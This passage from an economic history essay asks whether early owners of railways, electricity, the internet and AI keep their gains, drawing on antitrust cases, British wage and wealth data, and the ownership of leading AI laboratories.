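Line sharing lasted less than four years as a general right. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the FCC had not properly considered competition from cable companies. The FCC then phased out line sharing for new customers, and in 2005 it stopped requiring phone companies to sell broadband access to independent internet providers. Several rivals that depended on leased lines had already gone bankrupt when the dot-com boom ended, so the rule's removal was not the only reason they failed.

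Brookings sums up the thirty years since the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as "scale won". A 1982 antitrust settlement had split the old AT&T phone monopoly into a long-distance company and seven regional ones. Four of the regional companies now belong to the modern AT&T and two to Verizon.

In Britain, line sharing worked on a phone network that was about a century old. In 2005 BT, the former state phone monopoly, agreed to run its local lines as a separate division that treated rivals and its own retail business equally. By 2009 rivals were using more than five million of those lines. Line sharing in the United States therefore probably failed more because of how regulators and courts handled it than because of the age of the network.

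### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for priority. It resembles a common carrier's duty. American regulators and courts have changed the rules six times.

| Year | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | FCC, Democratic majority | Adopted rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination |
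| 2014 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Struck down most of them |
| 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority | Classed broadband as a common-carrier service and adopted stricter rules |
| 2017 | FCC, Republican majority | Repealed them |
| 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority | Restored them |
| 2025 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati | Struck them down |

The dispute over net neutrality is mostly about whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". Communications law lets the FCC impose common-carrier duties only on the first, and does not clearly classify broadband as either. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so each new majority at the FCC could change the classification. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide such questions themselves. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati did so and ruled that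 broadband is an information service. The groups that had defended the rules chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so restoring federal rules would probably require a new law. California's own net neutrality law remains in force.

In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railroad rates, and Congress gave it that power in 1906. Courts first rejected the FCC's authority over broadband in 2010, and Congress has still not granted it.

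It is hard to say who gained from these changes. Providers did not start blocking websites widely after the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules. Opponents of the rules take this as evidence that they were unnecessary. Supporters reply that state laws and the prospect of new federal rules kept providers cautious.

### Personal data

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers and enforces competition law, asked Congress for a general law on online privacy. Congress had protected young children's data in 1998, but it still has not passed the broader law. About 20 states have since passed their own.

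Some of the companies that gained most from the lack of a privacy law were collecting little data when Congress declined to pass one. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) describes how Google at first matched advertisements to a person's search and did not track people around the web. It began tracking them after going public in 2004, under pressure from investors to find new revenue. Its purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, completed in 2008, extended its reach across other companies' websites. The lack of a law therefore became most valuable several years after Congress's decision.

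The European Union revised its rules much more. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The law seems to have helped the largest companies at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

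Apple may have had a larger effect on the data business than any regulator. In 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly eight times its largest GDPR fine. The change moved a decision about data from one very large company to another, so it did not spread control more widely.

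The EU's Digital Markets Act directly targets the market power of "gatekeepers", companies that run a very large platform, such as a search engine or app store, between businesses and consumers. Since March 2024 it has banned them from favouring their own services in rankings or combining personal data across services without consent. They must also let users choose a browser and install other app stores, and WhatsApp must connect with rival apps that ask. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a free version of its apps with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

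The act has changed terms more than market shares. Mozilla reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany, from a very small base, after Apple had to show a choice of browsers. Google handled about nine-tenths of European searches both before the rules applied and a year later, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Two or three years may be too short to judge, as it was for American railroad rate control after 1906.

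### Did the early companies stay on top?

The leaders changed a great deal in the first decade after the backbone closed, and much less since.

| Service | About 1998 | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yahoo, AltaVista, Lycos | Google | Google |
| Social networks | GeoCities and AOL's chat rooms | Myspace and Facebook | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok |
| Online shopping, US | Amazon and eBay | eBay and Amazon | Amazon |
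| Web browser | Netscape and Internet Explorer | Internet Explorer | Chrome |
| Home internet, US | AOL | Phone and cable companies, led by AT&T and Comcast | Phone and cable companies, led by Comcast and Charter |

Most of the leading companies of 1998 were gone or much reduced by 2008. AOL was valuable enough in January 2000 to agree to buy the media group Time Warner, but it sold for only $4.4 billion in 2015. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, both after private carriers had taken over the backbone. Amazon is the main exception. It opened in 1995 and still leads.

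One reason for the turnover is that most customers were not online yet. Well under half of American adults used the internet in 1998, compared with about three-quarters in 2008. AltaVista led among a small group of early users, but millions of others had not yet formed habits. An early lead therefore mattered much less, as in the fast-growing version of Arthur's urn.

Antitrust law may also have helped. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to break up Microsoft but agreed that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by shutting out the Netscape browser. A settlement then stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. Some scholars think this left room for Google, which depended on people reaching it through Microsoft's browser, but there is no good way to test the idea.

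The companies at the top have been more stable since 2008 than the services people use. Many users moved from Facebook to Instagram, but Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012. Microsoft lost the browser market to Google, which was already dominant in search. Between 2001 and 2020 Google made more than 260 acquisitions, including YouTube and Android, according to a congressional count that Vaheesan cites. The largest newcomer to break in without being bought was TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018. Congress then forced its Chinese owner, for reasons of national security, to give up control of the American business, which went to a group of mostly American investors in January 2026. The transfer did not make social media less concentrated.

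If the internet had a critical window, it seems to have closed for search by the mid-2000s and for social networks by about 2012, not in the years around 1995. Regulators who wanted to keep these markets open would have done better to look closely at purchases such as DoubleClick and Instagram than to back a particular search engine in 1996.

### The cases against Google and Meta

American authorities began to challenge these positions in court in 2020. They have won two of the three cases decided so far, but judges have not broken up any company.

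**Google search.** The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the exclusive default. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale and instead ordered changes in conduct, including a ban on exclusive contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025).

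The final judgment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) requires Google to give qualified rivals information about its index of the web and some data about its users, and to supply them with search results and text advertisements. Rivals must show every year that they still plan to compete, to prevent companies from signing up only to obtain the data. A technical committee helps to enforce the rules. Google can still pay to be the default search engine, because Judge Mehta thought a ban on payments would harm the companies that receive them. The judgment lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), so it will end in about 2031 unless the courts change it.

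Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to reverse the finding that it broke the law. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

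**Google's advertising technology.** The second case, from January 2023, concerns the software that websites use to sell advertising space. In April 2025 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally forced publishers who wanted access to its auction exchange to use its tool for managing advertisements. The government asked her to make Google sell the exchange, but she refused in September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that Google must instead make its tools work with rival products, give publishers more auction data and appoint a monitor. Google is appealing, and the Justice Department has not ruled out appealing too.

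**Meta.** In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It lost in November 2025. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) explains that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of its position when it bought the two companies. Meta's apps had about 30 percent of the time people spent on social media if TikTok and YouTube are counted, and 54 percent if TikTok is counted but YouTube is not, according to Judge James Boasberg's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He considered neither share large enough for a monopoly. In October 2026 the FTC asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (MediaPost, 2026).

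Boasberg also relied on evidence that Meta's position was eroding. Without YouTube in the count, its share was 58 percent in 2022 and 54 percent in 2025. The two figures come from economists on opposite sides of the case, so some of the fall may reflect their methods. The stronger evidence is how much Meta had to change. By 2025, posts from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest on material from strangers, especially short videos like TikTok's.

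The Meta case shows how delay can weaken a challenge even when an owner has not become more powerful. The FTC let the Instagram purchase through in 2012, sued in 2020 and got a verdict in 2025. Judge Boasberg points out that his 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether the case could proceed did not mention TikTok. By the trial, the market in which Meta had bought a small rival no longer existed in the same form.

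Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government against Google, thinks the judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. Investors don't seem to have expected much harm to Google. In the year after Mehta refused to break Google up, the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, rose 45 percent, adding $1.3 trillion to the company's value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Enthusiasm about AI explains some of that rise. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

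### Is AI already displacing the incumbents?

Both judges in the Google cases gave as a reason for restraint that new technology might weaken the company's dominance. Mehta wrote that chatbots were not close to replacing search but "may yet prove to be game changers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). Brinkema thought AI could transform online advertising before a breakup of Google's business was complete.

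There is evidence for this view. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. An Apple executive testified during the search case that searches in Safari had fallen in April 2025 for the first time. By StatCounter's count, Google's share of searches worldwide also fell below 90 percent in late 2024 for the first time in almost a decade, though that count leaves out most questions people ask chatbots.

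Google disputed the Apple testimony and said its total number of searches was still growing. Its advertising sales are now close to $400 billion a year, and it has built AI answers into its own search page. AI has changed how people look for information, but Google has so far kept its lead and its income from search. Google is also one of the strongest AI companies.

Mehta's judgment tries to keep the new market open. It covers AI products that answer general questions, and he named OpenAI as a company that should easily qualify for Google's data. This could help a new technology displace an incumbent, and it is much easier to do now than after Google has extended its lead into that market. But if the judges are wrong about AI, their confidence in it will have helped preserve two positions that they found Google had protected illegally.

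### Thirty years is not long enough

The stability since 2008 may not last, and statistics can't yet tell us whether it will. Suppose that Google, Amazon and Facebook each had a 2 percent chance every year of losing their place near the top. Half of all such companies would fall within about 34 years. The chance that all three would survive the 18 years from 2008 to 2026 is

0.98^(3 × 18) ≈ 34 percent

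Even if each company had a 4 percent chance of falling each year, so that half of such companies fell within 17 years, all three would still survive about one time in nine. The three are also easy to pick out now because they survived. Someone choosing in 2008 might well have picked Yahoo, eBay and Myspace.

Present stability therefore can't reliably show whether these companies will last for a few decades or for centuries. The commercial internet is also younger than Georgia's land division was when the division's effect on farm sizes began to fade.

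## Whether incomes followed ownership

British records of wages, profits and rents are the best evidence on Huang and Manning's assumption that income largely follows ownership. They go back more than two centuries, while thirty years of internet history is too short to show whether an early division of income lasts. Histories of who owned the land or the railways aren't enough to test the assumption, because a family can keep an asset for generations while the income from it shrinks relative to other people's incomes.

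### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels claimed in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich at their workers' expense. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared national output per worker with Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' inflation-adjusted pay and found that Engels had been largely right about the decades before 1845.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
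| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

From 1800 to 1830, real wages did not grow. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40. Workers regained their old share by about 1900.

Allen explains the pause with a model in which people save from their property income. New machines made capital more profitable, and the average return on it rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Owners reinvested much of this income, but they needed decades to build up as much capital as the new technology could use. While capital was scarce, its owners collected most of the gains. Once capital had caught up, wages rose in line with output.

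In Allen's account, workers' share of income recovered while the factory owners kept their factories, which counts against the view that an early division of income becomes permanent without reform. But Allen had too little data to estimate the model, so he chose parameter values that fitted British history. While wages were recovering, more workers also gained the vote, unions grew, and cheap American grain cut the price of bread. Wages could have recovered without these changes, but the model can't prove it.

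### The dispute over wages and output

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more than owners did. He uses a different price index, which puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 percent. He also estimates that output per person rose by only 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, compared with an earlier estimate of 73 percent.

Allen replies on wages in *Pessimism preserved*, which combines the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indexes and gets a result close to Feinstein's. On output, Allen objects that Clark relied on rents in new leases, which rise ahead of average rents when prices are rising. If ten houses rent for £10 each and a landlord relets one for £20, the average rent rises to £11, but an estimate based only on new leases would be £20.

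The objection about rents is convincing, and a separate estimate of productivity growth based on prices also supports the faster growth in output. The reply on wages is weaker because it depends on one scholar's judgement about which parts of each index are best, but even Clark's wage series contains a pause.

Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983) had already rejected the pessimistic view, though it found that more skilled workers gained most.

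Another criticism concerns how historians estimate yearly incomes, usually by multiplying a daily wage by 250 days. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead uses 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, plus the estimated value of their board and lodging. These incomes grew much more closely in line with output per person than the daily-wage estimates did. Workers' share of national income still fell below 60 percent in early industrialisation, but then recovered to about 65 percent.

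Workers probably had to work longer hours for their yearly incomes to keep up with output. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. A labourer who goes from 250 days to 330 earns 32 percent more a year even if a day's pay buys no more than before. Their evidence is thin for any one decade, because the payments they use are spread over almost six centuries. They also assume that day labourers earned about as much in a year as men on annual contracts, who by 1871 were only 16 percent of hired farm workers.

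### Where the gains went

The strongest challenge to Allen's account comes from better estimates of national output. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) first corrects the original comparison. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 39 percent, not 46, and the wage series Allen used rose by 18 percent, not 12. Wages in 1840 were therefore about 15 percent, rather than 23 percent, below the level they would have reached had they kept pace with output per worker.

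Crafts then combines Allen's wage figures with the new output estimates. The first three columns of figures set 1770 at 100, and the last three give shares of national income.

| Year | Output per worker | Pay, in goods workers bought | Pay, in goods Britain produced | Wages | Land rent | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
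| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 9% | 31% |

The two measures of pay differ because workers made cloth and bought bread. Suppose a weaver makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which sell for a shilling a yard, and earns ten shillings. A better loom doubles the output to 40 yards, and competition cuts the price to sixpence. The weaver still earns ten shillings, which buys no more bread than before. The week's cloth still sells for 20 shillings, so the owner still keeps ten after wages, and the gain goes to people who buy cloth.

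Many of those people lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of its imports. This fits Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small part of the value of what they create.

Profits took a larger share of national income, and most of that gain came from the share going to landowners. In 1873 great landowners and squires still held more than half of England and Wales, yet rent from land had already fallen from 22 percent of national income to less than 9 percent without any land reform. Rents had risen slowly after inflation, so landed families had not become poorer, but income from factories, railways and houses had grown much faster.

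In Crafts's figures, profits are whatever is left after wages and rents, so any error in those two ends up in the profit share. Together, the newer studies make it doubtful that owners took a large and lasting share of income from workers as a whole. They give much stronger evidence that living standards rose very slowly, with real pay growing by about 12 percent in the fifty years after 1770.

### The objection from ITIF

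The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid technological change, thinks that people who treat the pause as a warning about AI have misread history. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (December 2025) argues that wages did not take half a century to rise.

ITIF quotes one study which found that workers' gains were "even bigger after 1820" than optimists had thought. But 1820 is 50 years after the usual starting date for the industrial revolution, so workers may still have waited half a century for large gains. ITIF also cites what appears to be the published version of Crafts's paper for the finding that workers' share of income changed little, which is a fair reply to anyone who says factory owners took nearly everything. But Crafts also finds that the goods workers could buy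 lagged behind output, and ITIF (2020) had itself reported that wages rose more slowly than output per worker between 1770 and 1820.

ITIF blames some of the hardship on bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars. These help explain why workers waited, but they don't show that the wait was short. The war debt also moved income to another kind of owner, the holders of government bonds. After Parliament abolished income tax in 1816, the government relied heavily on taxes on everyday goods such as beer, tea and sugar, and it used much of the revenue to pay interest to bondholders.

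Slow productivity growth is ITIF's best argument. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year until 1830, so there was little gain to share. Even at 0.4 percent a year, output per worker takes about 170 years to double. If AI raises output quickly, Britain's experience during a period of slow growth offers little reassurance about how the gains would be shared. Crafts advises economists seeking a precedent for rapid labour-saving change to look elsewhere.

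### Electricity and American pay

American factory workers had no comparable pause when electricity arrived. The economist Albert Rees estimated that real hourly earnings in manufacturing rose by 37 percent between 1890 and 1914. According to the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright, labour cost American industry 50 to 70 percent more in real terms in the 1920s than a decade earlier. War and new laws had cut off mass immigration, and David and Wright think that expensive labour pushed managers to reorganise factories around electric motors. If so, higher wages were partly a cause of electrification as well as an effect.

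Studies that isolate the effects of electricity find that it hurt some workers. Rowena Gray compared American states whose factories electrified at different speeds between 1880 and 1940. Electricity reduced demand for manual work that required dexterity and paid middling wages, and increased demand for clerical and planning work. Miguel Morin studied the concrete industry from 1929 to 1935, when the price of electricity changed more in some states than in others. Where power became cheaper, plants bought more electrical equipment, cut jobs and paid a smaller share of their income in wages. His study covers only one industry during a depression, when managers had little reason to expand output.

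Some of the gains from rural electrification went to people who already owned property. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini followed rural counties as the grid reached them between 1930 and 1960, and found that access to power raised both farm employment and rural property values.

The clearest evidence on which workers lose out from automation comes from telephone exchanges. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed automatic switching in more than half of the American network, city by city, so James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare cities before and after the change. The number of young women working as operators fell by more than half. Young women who reached working age afterwards found jobs at the same rate as before, often as typists or in restaurants. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working.

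Kishtainy, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes this as a general pattern in which machines take over some tasks, reducing workers' share of income, and the same technology later creates new tasks for people. The operators' case shows that the people who lost the old tasks do not necessarily get the new ones.

Across the American economy, employees' pay rose from a little over half of national income in 1929 to about two-thirds in 1970. Some of that increase came from farmers and shopkeepers taking jobs, because the statistics don't count their earlier earnings as employees' pay.

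Differences in pay narrowed suddenly in the 1940s. Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo, who called this the Great Compression, found that a man at the 90th percentile of pay earned about four times as much as one at the 10th in 1940, and about three times as much in 1950. During the war, employers needed a federal board's approval to raise wages, and the board approved increases for low-paid workers more readily. Demand for unskilled labour was also high, unions were growing, and more young people had finished high school. The gap stayed narrower for decades after the wartime controls ended, but by the late 1980s it had returned to roughly its 1940 level.

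The compression came about 60 years after Edison's first power station. Without the war it might have come later, or been smaller.

### A century of top wealth shares

Gains in wealth take much longer to spread than gains in wages. Peter Lindert estimated that the richest 1 percent held about 55 percent of personal wealth in England and Wales in 1810 and about 61 percent in 1875. Wealth therefore became more concentrated for most of the century in which wages recovered.

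The later British figures below come from a series by Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli, based mainly on the estates of people who died. The American figures up to 1980 are from Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who worked backwards from income tax records, and the latest is from the Federal Reserve.

| Date | Britain, share of richest 1% | United States, share of richest 1% |
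|---|---|---|
| About 1913 | About two-thirds | About 45% |
| About 1950 | About 45% | About 30% |
| About 1980 | About 20% | Under 25% |
| Latest | About 20% | About 32% (late 2025) |

Wealth concentration in Britain fell from 67 to 20 percent between 1914 and 1980, which implies a half-life of about 38 years. But the fall followed a century or more of rising concentration, so comparing 1810 with 1910 would show no decline at all. In the United States, concentration fell by less and then partly returned. The 2025 figure is the highest in the Federal Reserve's series, which starts at about 23 percent in 1989.

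### War, taxes or homes

Scholars agree that top wealth shares fell a great deal but disagree about why. In the valley with the single mill, suppose the brewer's mill is worth £2,000 and everyone else's property £1,000, so the brewer owns two-thirds of the wealth. That share could fall to a fifth in at least three ways.

- A flood destroys most of the mill, leaving it worth £250. The brewer has a fifth of £1,250, and nobody else is any richer.
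- The parish takes £1,400 of the brewer's wealth and shares it out. The brewer has a fifth of £3,000.
- The other villagers build £7,000 worth of cottages. The brewer has a fifth of £10,000 and has lost nothing.

Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. On this view, a fair early arrangement is very valuable, because chances to change an unfair one are rare, cannot be planned and come with great suffering.

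In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty gives more weight to what governments did during and after the disasters. The return on capital normally exceeds the growth of the economy, so large fortunes tend to grow faster than incomes. Between 1914 and 1945, wars, inflation, rent controls and nationalisation shrank these fortunes, and steep taxes then stopped them from recovering. The top rate of British estate duty rose from 15 percent in 1910 to 80 percent in 1949. Piketty's account implies that a country can still reduce concentrated ownership late, but that it will return unless the taxes stay in place.

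In *Richer and More Equal*, Daniel Waldenström thinks wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary families acquired homes and pensions, which grew faster than the fortunes of the rich. Those fortunes mostly survived. In England and Wales, the proportion of households that owned their home rose from about 23 percent in 1918 to nearly 70 percent by 2000. Waldenström's account implies that ownership doesn't have to be divided early, since later savings can dilute an early concentration. This requires that ordinary people can earn enough to save and can borrow to buy a house.

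The timing in Britain fits Waldenström's explanation fairly well. The top share fell by about 22 percentage points up to 1950 and by about 25 in the next three decades of peace. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its top share also fell, from more than half to under a fifth. But peacetime taxes were partly a product of war, and Sweden taxed heavily too, so neither the British timing nor the Swedish decline rules out Piketty's explanation. In the United States, about two-thirds of the fall came before 1950, when the Depression and the war mattered most.

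British income data also support Piketty. In 1911, tax officials privately estimated that the roughly 5 percent of the population with taxable incomes got about 60 percent of that income from property. Falling property income accounts for most of the decline in top incomes over the next four decades.

The spread of home ownership is also hard to separate from politics. The share of American households that owned their home fell slightly between 1900 and 1940, then rose from 44 to 62 percent by 1960, after the federal government began insuring mortgages and lending to veterans. Waldenström is probably right that most of the lasting spread of wealth came from new assets rather than confiscated ones, but governments strongly influenced who could buy those assets.

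### How long the first generations waited

The table takes the start of each transition and the first evidence that gains had spread widely.

| Transition | Start | Evidence of broad gains | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | 1770 | Real wages begin to rise quickly, 1830s and 1840s | 60–70 |
| British factories | 1770 | Top wealth share begins to fall, about 1914 | About 145 |
| American electricity | 1882 | Large rise in factory wages, about 1920 | About 40 |
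| American electricity | 1882 | Pay gaps narrow, 1940s | About 60 |
| American internet | 1995 | None yet in top wealth shares | 31 so far |

British railways have no separate delay in wage growth to measure, because wages began to rise quickly within about 15 years of the first main lines, at the end of the long delay that began with the factories. Enclosure has none either. Rising wages eventually helped the commoners' descendants, but as workers in other trades, not as holders of the rights their families had lost.

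By Crafts's figures, average real pay rose 6 percent between 1780 and 1820, the whole working life of someone who started at 15 and stopped at 55. It rose 39 percent between 1820 and 1860. An American who started work at 15 in 1882, the year Edison's station opened, was 53 in 1920 and in their seventies when pay gaps narrowed.

Some workers fared much worse than the average. Handloom weavers gained at first, because machine spinning made yarn cheap and demand for weaving rose sharply. Their weekly earnings peaked at 23 shillings in 1805 and fell to just over six by 1830, a drop of almost three-quarters within one working life. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

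Family circumstances also made a large difference to living standards. *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850* (Weisdorf, Humphries and Horrell, 2021) finds that a man's work alone rarely kept a family at a respectable standard. *Life-cycle living standards of intact and disrupted English working families, 1260-1850* (Horrell and Humphries, 2020) finds that small families with both parents present did well after 1700, but large or broken ones depended on child labour and poor relief until 1830.

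The first generations might still have been worse off without the new technology. Britain's population grew more than twice as fast between 1770 and 1820 as its economy could previously have supported at constant wages. Crafts calculates that, based on earlier experience, this should have cut real wages by about a quarter, so a rise of 12 percent was a good outcome for the average worker.

That is a reason to welcome the technology, but it does not justify the delay in sharing its gains. Wages recovered too late for a weaver who died poor in 1835, and new office jobs for 18-year-olds did not help a telephone operator who lost her job at 30. British workers' share of income eventually recovered, but the gains went mostly to people other than those who had lost out, in different jobs. People who lose work to a new technology therefore need help within a few years, even if every arrangement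 described here would eventually have been undone.

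## Whether AI arrangements would harden faster

American railroads kept their freedom to set prices for about 50 years, and the holding companies that dominated American electricity lasted about 30. Many people who want early policy on AI think its owners could entrench themselves sooner and hold on for longer. There are good reasons to expect this and some good reasons to expect the opposite, and most have precedents in the history of railways, electricity or the internet.

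### Who owns the leading laboratories

By December 2026 three companies made the strongest publicly available models.

| Laboratory | Main owners | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and staff, Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) | The seven founders, alongside a trust that elects most of the directors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (27% in October 2025), the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
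| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's founders, through shares with extra votes |

OpenAI and Anthropic began without large data centres of their own, and they raised much of their money from the companies that sell them chips and computing power. Microsoft received 27 percent of OpenAI in a restructuring (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) puts the completed round at $122 billion and the company's value at about $852 billion, so Amazon's money would buy roughly 6 percent. Microsoft's share has probably changed since the restructuring, because the new shares diluted it and Microsoft also invested in the round.

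Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a supplier. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. The OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025 percent of that value, though shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

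Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calculates that their shares were worth roughly $308 billion at the November IPO price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, although their terms limit when it can.

Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic while selling its own models, and Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in both. The seven groups that controlled American railroads in 1906 had similar links through shared directors. Unlike those directors, Amazon and Google, which also owns part of Anthropic, have no vote there, so they have less power over the company than their stakes suggest.

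### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which raised $93.5 billion before fees. Many news stories give $81.3 billion because they leave out the 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

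The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, the founders and about 5,300 employees held roughly $433 billion, according to an estimate by the financier Steven Rattner cited in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026). *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) puts the founders' holdings at $163 billion. That leaves about $270 billion for employees, consistent with the figure of more than $270 billion that *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) takes from the company's filings.

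The $433 billion almost exactly matched the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million households. The shares fell 8.5 percent the next day, which again left the holdings worth less than those households' combined wealth. At about $88 a share, the holdings would be worth around $390 billion. Fore gives $350 billion, a bigger drop than the share price explains.

The founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares, but doing so would not give up their control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to any profit. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can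 overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over once enough founders leave. The special share separates control from ownership in one step, whereas Insull's rivals needed layers of holding companies to control a utility while investing very little in it.

Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares in the flotation, so the first owners still hold most of the gains. For now, a new tax or price limit would fall largely on the people who received the windfall, as it would have on the Harts in the mill story before they sold to the brewer.

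### The speed of progress

Anthropic is five years old. A tenth of the company would have cost about $97 billion at the valuation its investors agreed in May 2026, and about $150 billion by the November flotation. Governments move much more slowly. The Supreme Court upheld the 1935 act's "death sentence" for holding companies eleven years after the act passed. Delay in the courts helped the railroads after 1887 and Meta more recently, so an industry that changes faster than the law should be harder to reform.

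Fast growth has also displaced early leaders. AltaVista and Myspace lost their leads because most of their markets' eventual customers had not yet arrived. AI companies could lose theirs in the same way, unless being ahead helps a company move faster.

Anthropic's business plan depends on that possibility. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company must use its models to build better models, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. But faster research hardens a lead only if rivals can't soon get the same tools. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead and its new tools double the pace of its research. If rivals carry on at the old pace, a year later the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress to their 12, and the gap has grown from 3 months' worth to 15. If rivals get equally good tools three months after the leader, the gap stops growing at six months' worth. They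 can cover that in three months at the doubled pace, so they are no further behind in time than when they started.

### Workers who lose their bargaining power

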